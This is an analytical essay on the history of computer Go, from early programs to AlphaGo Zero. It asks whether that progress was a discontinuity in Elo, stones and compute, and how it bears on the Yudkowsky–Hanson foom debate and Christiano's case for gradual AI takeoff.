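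AlphaGo was well ahead of other Go programs, but they were also improving quickly by then, and the plateau was ending even without AlphaGo. Go programmers had begun to consider deep convolutional networks in late 2014. Brundage reported that Facebook's program had gained two or three grades within a few months to reach 5 dan on the KGS server, and that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan there in January 2016. Later in 2016, after DeepMind had published its method, Zen won one of three even games against Cho Chikun.

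All these levels are rough estimates. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that Kim put MoGo at 2 to 3 dan, which is two or three grades above what the formula gives. People could also learn to exploit a program. In 1995, two strong young players who had met Handtalk only once lost to it after giving it 13 stones. Three years later, an amateur of only 5 kyu who had studied its weaknesses gave it 20 stones and won. By the formula, the first result puts Handtalk at 7 or 8 kyu and the second at about 24 kyu.

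### How the answer depends on the measure

Go programs overtook people at about the time the trend predicted, but then surpassed them by much more than it predicted. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who generally expects gradual progress, estimated the size of this jump in a 2021 discussion that Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published as a transcript. He put earlier progress at about 200 Elo points a year and AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero, at about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so AlphaGo Zero was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for faster match hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates ratings. This left seven to nine years, but his overall best guess was ten. Earlier the same day, he had estimated five or six years by measuring progress in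 stones instead of Elo points.

*Discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines a moderate discontinuity as a single jump equal to 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and a large one as a jump of at least 100 years. The group's page on Go gives dates but does not calculate a discontinuity. Christiano's ten years would be right at the lower limit, but they accumulated over several versions in two years. The largest single step, from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Fan on many machines, was 1,215 points, or about six years at Christiano's rate. AlphaGo therefore falls short of a discontinuity by this standard, but it is close enough that a different estimate of the earlier rate could change the result.

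Progress looks smoother when measured against training compute instead of time. Elo rose by about 260 points per doubling of compute between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, and by about 200 between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero's longer run. AlphaGo gained around 1,000 points a year over this period, five times the earlier rate, but the gain per doubling stayed roughly the same. This measure can't show whether AlphaGo departed from the earlier trend, however, because the earlier tree search programs did most of their computing during play and have no comparable training figures.

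Brundage tried to allow for match hardware instead. He noted that AlphaGo with a single GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and that adding hardware raised its rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. This comparison probably understates how much the method improved. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, so AlphaGo's weakest version would have won about 83 per cent of games against it. That version also had only two seconds per move, while Crazy Stone had five.

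Measuring the pace in years gives the widest range of answers. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates beginner-level programs to 1987 or earlier and superhuman play to 2017, so programs took at least 30 years to cross the human range. But they took only one year to go from needing a four-stone handicap to beating Lee Sedol. The time from idea to AlphaGo Zero is 58 years counting from Samuel's self-play, 21 from Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts, 11 from tree search, or two from the residual network, which image researchers introduced in late 2015.

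### Could anyone have predicted it from computing?

Two of AlphaGo Zero's most useful parts, Monte Carlo tree search and residual layers, came after 1996, which counts against the claim that everything was in print by then. Someone in 1996 would also have needed to know which of the available ideas would work and how much computing they required, which no one did.

Even knowing how much training compute was needed would not have been enough to predict the date accurately. Suppose a forecaster in 2012 had known that AlphaGo Lee would need 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP of training. AlexNet, a large run for that year, had used 4.7 × 10¹⁷, so training compute still had to double 12 times. It had been doubling about every 18 months since TD-Gammon, and at that rate it would have reached AlphaGo Lee's level in 2030. The same calculation gives 2041 for AlphaGo Zero's longer run. Both dates miss by much more than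 Coulom's guess did.

The calculation fails because companies began spending far more on training after 2012. Extra processing power also did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info, while chess programs used it to search deeper. Tree search then made faster machines useful again. Extrapolating the trend in playing strength would have worked better than reasoning from ideas and hardware, although nothing guaranteed that the trend would continue.

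### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one AI system could improve itself so quickly that it outdid the rest of the world, which they called "foom". The broader term "fast takeoff" means a rapid rise from human-level to far greater ability. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his view that foom was possible.

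Yudkowsky's first premise was that Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to hold AI back. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and got stronger. This supports Yudkowsky, because the knowledge proved unnecessary, but dropping it was not the main source of the improvement. AlphaGo Master had already made most of the gain while still using human games.

Yudkowsky also argued that one laboratory, DeepMind, had moved far ahead with a simple design, whereas Hanson expected AI to depend on many specialised components from many companies. Yudkowsky attributed the lead to Google's TPUs, to DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas such as residual networks, or to both. TPUs are specialised components and residual networks came from other researchers, so this example partly supports Hanson. The lead was also short, since Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached superhuman strength by 2019.

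Yudkowsky mainly emphasized speed. In about two years, Go programs had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them, without needing to redesign themselves. To the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, he replied that people had all the same information and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days.

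The argument is most vulnerable in its reliance on an exact simulator, which let AlphaGo Zero play 4.9 million games in those three days. One person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many. An AI system that has to wait for a crop to grow or a drug trial to finish can't gain experience that quickly, however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky anticipated a version of this reply too, and asked anyone who relied on it to state it openly and watch for evidence against it.

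Hanson replied that the debate had been about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more of the many simple tools in computer science that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. In his experience with software, most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and the details matter more than the overall design. After the earlier AlphaGo matches, he had argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that innovation comes in lumps of different sizes, but that big lumps are rare and most of the value comes from small ones.

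Hanson's conclusion depends on broad ability being complicated, which he supported mainly by analogy with ordinary software. If a few simple methods could cover most tasks, finding the next one might matter a great deal. Readers of his reply objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced complicated combinations of parts with something simpler, which should count at least a little against his view. Later systems are stronger evidence. In 2021 Yudkowsky cited GPT-3 and MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which also learned Atari games. He called their generality shallow, but they achieved it with designs far simpler than an animal brain.

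### Christiano's case for gradual progress

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano expected AI to transform the world quickly but with plenty of warning. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubled within a single year. His reasoning, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed, has two main premises. The first is that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse. The second is that the slightly worse AI will already have almost as large an effect.

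Yudkowsky rejected the second premise. He argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not have 95 per cent of the ability. He gave the example of AlphaGo, which he said added little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in Go. He also argued that chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains, but chimpanzees have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano had already answered that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so AI's usefulness should improve more smoothly.

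His explanation for Go was more specific: very few people had worked on it, so a well-funded team could make a lot of progress at once. Important technologies attract more money, and after big early surprises they improve in small, predictable steps. He called this the difference between an innovation and an industry.

Chess offers a partial test of Christiano's explanation, because AlphaZero used the same method there and chess programs had far more earlier work behind them. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by about 52 Elo points in the 1,000-game match. At the historical rate of about 50 points a year, that is about one year of progress, compared with about ten in Go. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018, and only one equal to four years, in 2008. Frequent draws keep rating differences between top chess programs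 small, so the comparison is imperfect, but it still supports Christiano's explanation better than anything in the record of Go alone.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen afterwards to measure Go in stones to make progress look smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his general worry that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to plot, even if it didn't look gradual at the time. Christiano replied that his "stones" stood for a fixed Elo difference and that the graph he was using dated from before AlphaGo. This answers the charge about the graph, but it doesn't show that someone in 2015 would have trusted the long trend over three years of stagnation.

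A greater difficulty for Christiano's view is that people invest in ideas they already believe in. AI as a whole now attracts enormous sums, but only a few people may be working on an overlooked approach, as with Go. Christiano conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI developed the way AlphaZero did, progress would be extremely fast, but he thought this unlikely because so many people would be working on the problem by then.

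Yudkowsky's position has the opposite weakness. It allows for both smooth trends and sudden jumps, so it fits almost any result in a game and gains little support from each. Christiano repeatedly asked him for short-term predictions on which they disagreed, but got few. Yudkowsky regards the near future as mostly unpredictable and thinks economic growth could look normal until shortly before a takeoff.

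### What can one lineage prove?

The line of work from TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero is famous because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to how often old methods succeed. Suppose that in 1996 there were 20 methods as promising as self-play, and that only self-play produced a breakthrough in the next two decades. A promising method that has stalled today would then have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. If five of the 20 had succeeded, the chance would be 25 per cent, but the history of AlphaGo would be the same.

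Failures from the same field are easy to find. Samuel's signature tables beat his weighted sums in 1967 but led to no champion. Programmers spent years writing rules for GNU Go by hand. Plaat recalls many master's theses by stubborn students that only confirmed the general doubts about neural networks in games. Before 2013, a list of old ideas that had not worked would have included neural networks for board games, with TD-Gammon as the exception.

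The same bias affects waiting times. An average can include the 21 years from Tesauro and Galperin's rollouts to AlphaGo Zero only because that wait ended. Methods that have not yet succeeded have no final waiting time, so an average over successes makes the typical wait look too short.

A fairer study would choose its cases before knowing how they turned out. For example, it could take every learning method presented at one conference in 1996 and follow each to the present. AI Impacts came closer by looking at many technologies. Its report *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found ten events across 37 technological trends that were each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Very large jumps do happen, but they are probably more common in this sample than in technology generally, because the project started by collecting cases of potentially discontinuous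 progress.

After the Fan Hui match, Yudkowsky wrote that the result refuted the idea that progress always stays on a smooth trend. One exception is enough to refute that idea, but the date of the match is weak evidence of one, since programs were close to the trend of gaining one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero's rating two years later is much stronger evidence. Go is only one data point on how often other fields will depart from their trends.

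### Is its growth in computing typical?

Training compute grew about 2.5-fold a year from TD-Gammon 2.1 to AlphaGo Zero, and about 16-fold a year over the five years from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute for the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The first rate is therefore too slow to describe the current period, and the second is much too fast.

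AlphaGo Zero distorts the second figure because its training run was so large for its time. Researchers who fitted a trend to the record-setting training runs got a much better fit when they left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

Extrapolating from this point could go badly wrong, as the example of spending shows. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million, including earlier trial runs, and found that the cost of the largest experiments was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Even at the slower rate, after nine more years a single experiment would have cost about $27 trillion by late 2026, nearly the annual output of the United States economy.

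### AlphaGo as a precedent in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers mostly use AlphaGo to recommend a method. Modern Descartes uses the history of computer Go to propose steps for solving other hard problems, including language-model agents, self-driving cars, robotics and compilers. It advises developers to start with brute-force search and hand-written rules, then replace these with smarter search and learned rules. They should then alternate between improving search and improving learning, and only after that automate the whole cycle as reinforcement learning. The essay warns against starting with the last step, which it compares to putting rocket fuel in an ordinary car.

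The essay justifies the comparison by saying that these problems, like Go, have loosely specified goals and a huge number of possible solutions. They do share the huge number of solutions, but it is doubtful that Go's goal is loosely specified. It is hard to say who is ahead in the middle of a game, but the rules determine exactly who has won at the end. Compilers come fairly close to having such a clear result, since a computer can test whether a program runs correctly and how fast, but a digital assistant has no equivalent of the final score.

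In their 2025 essay on experience, Silver and Sutton stressed that AlphaGo's successors went further once they stopped learning from people, and they expected the same of AI in general. Modern Descartes drew nearly the opposite advice from the same history, giving more weight to the earlier versions that did learn from people. Jang, who built AutoGo in 2026, drew a lesson about cost. His program is an example of how quickly a result becomes cheap after someone has achieved it, which is easier to measure than how soon the next result will come.
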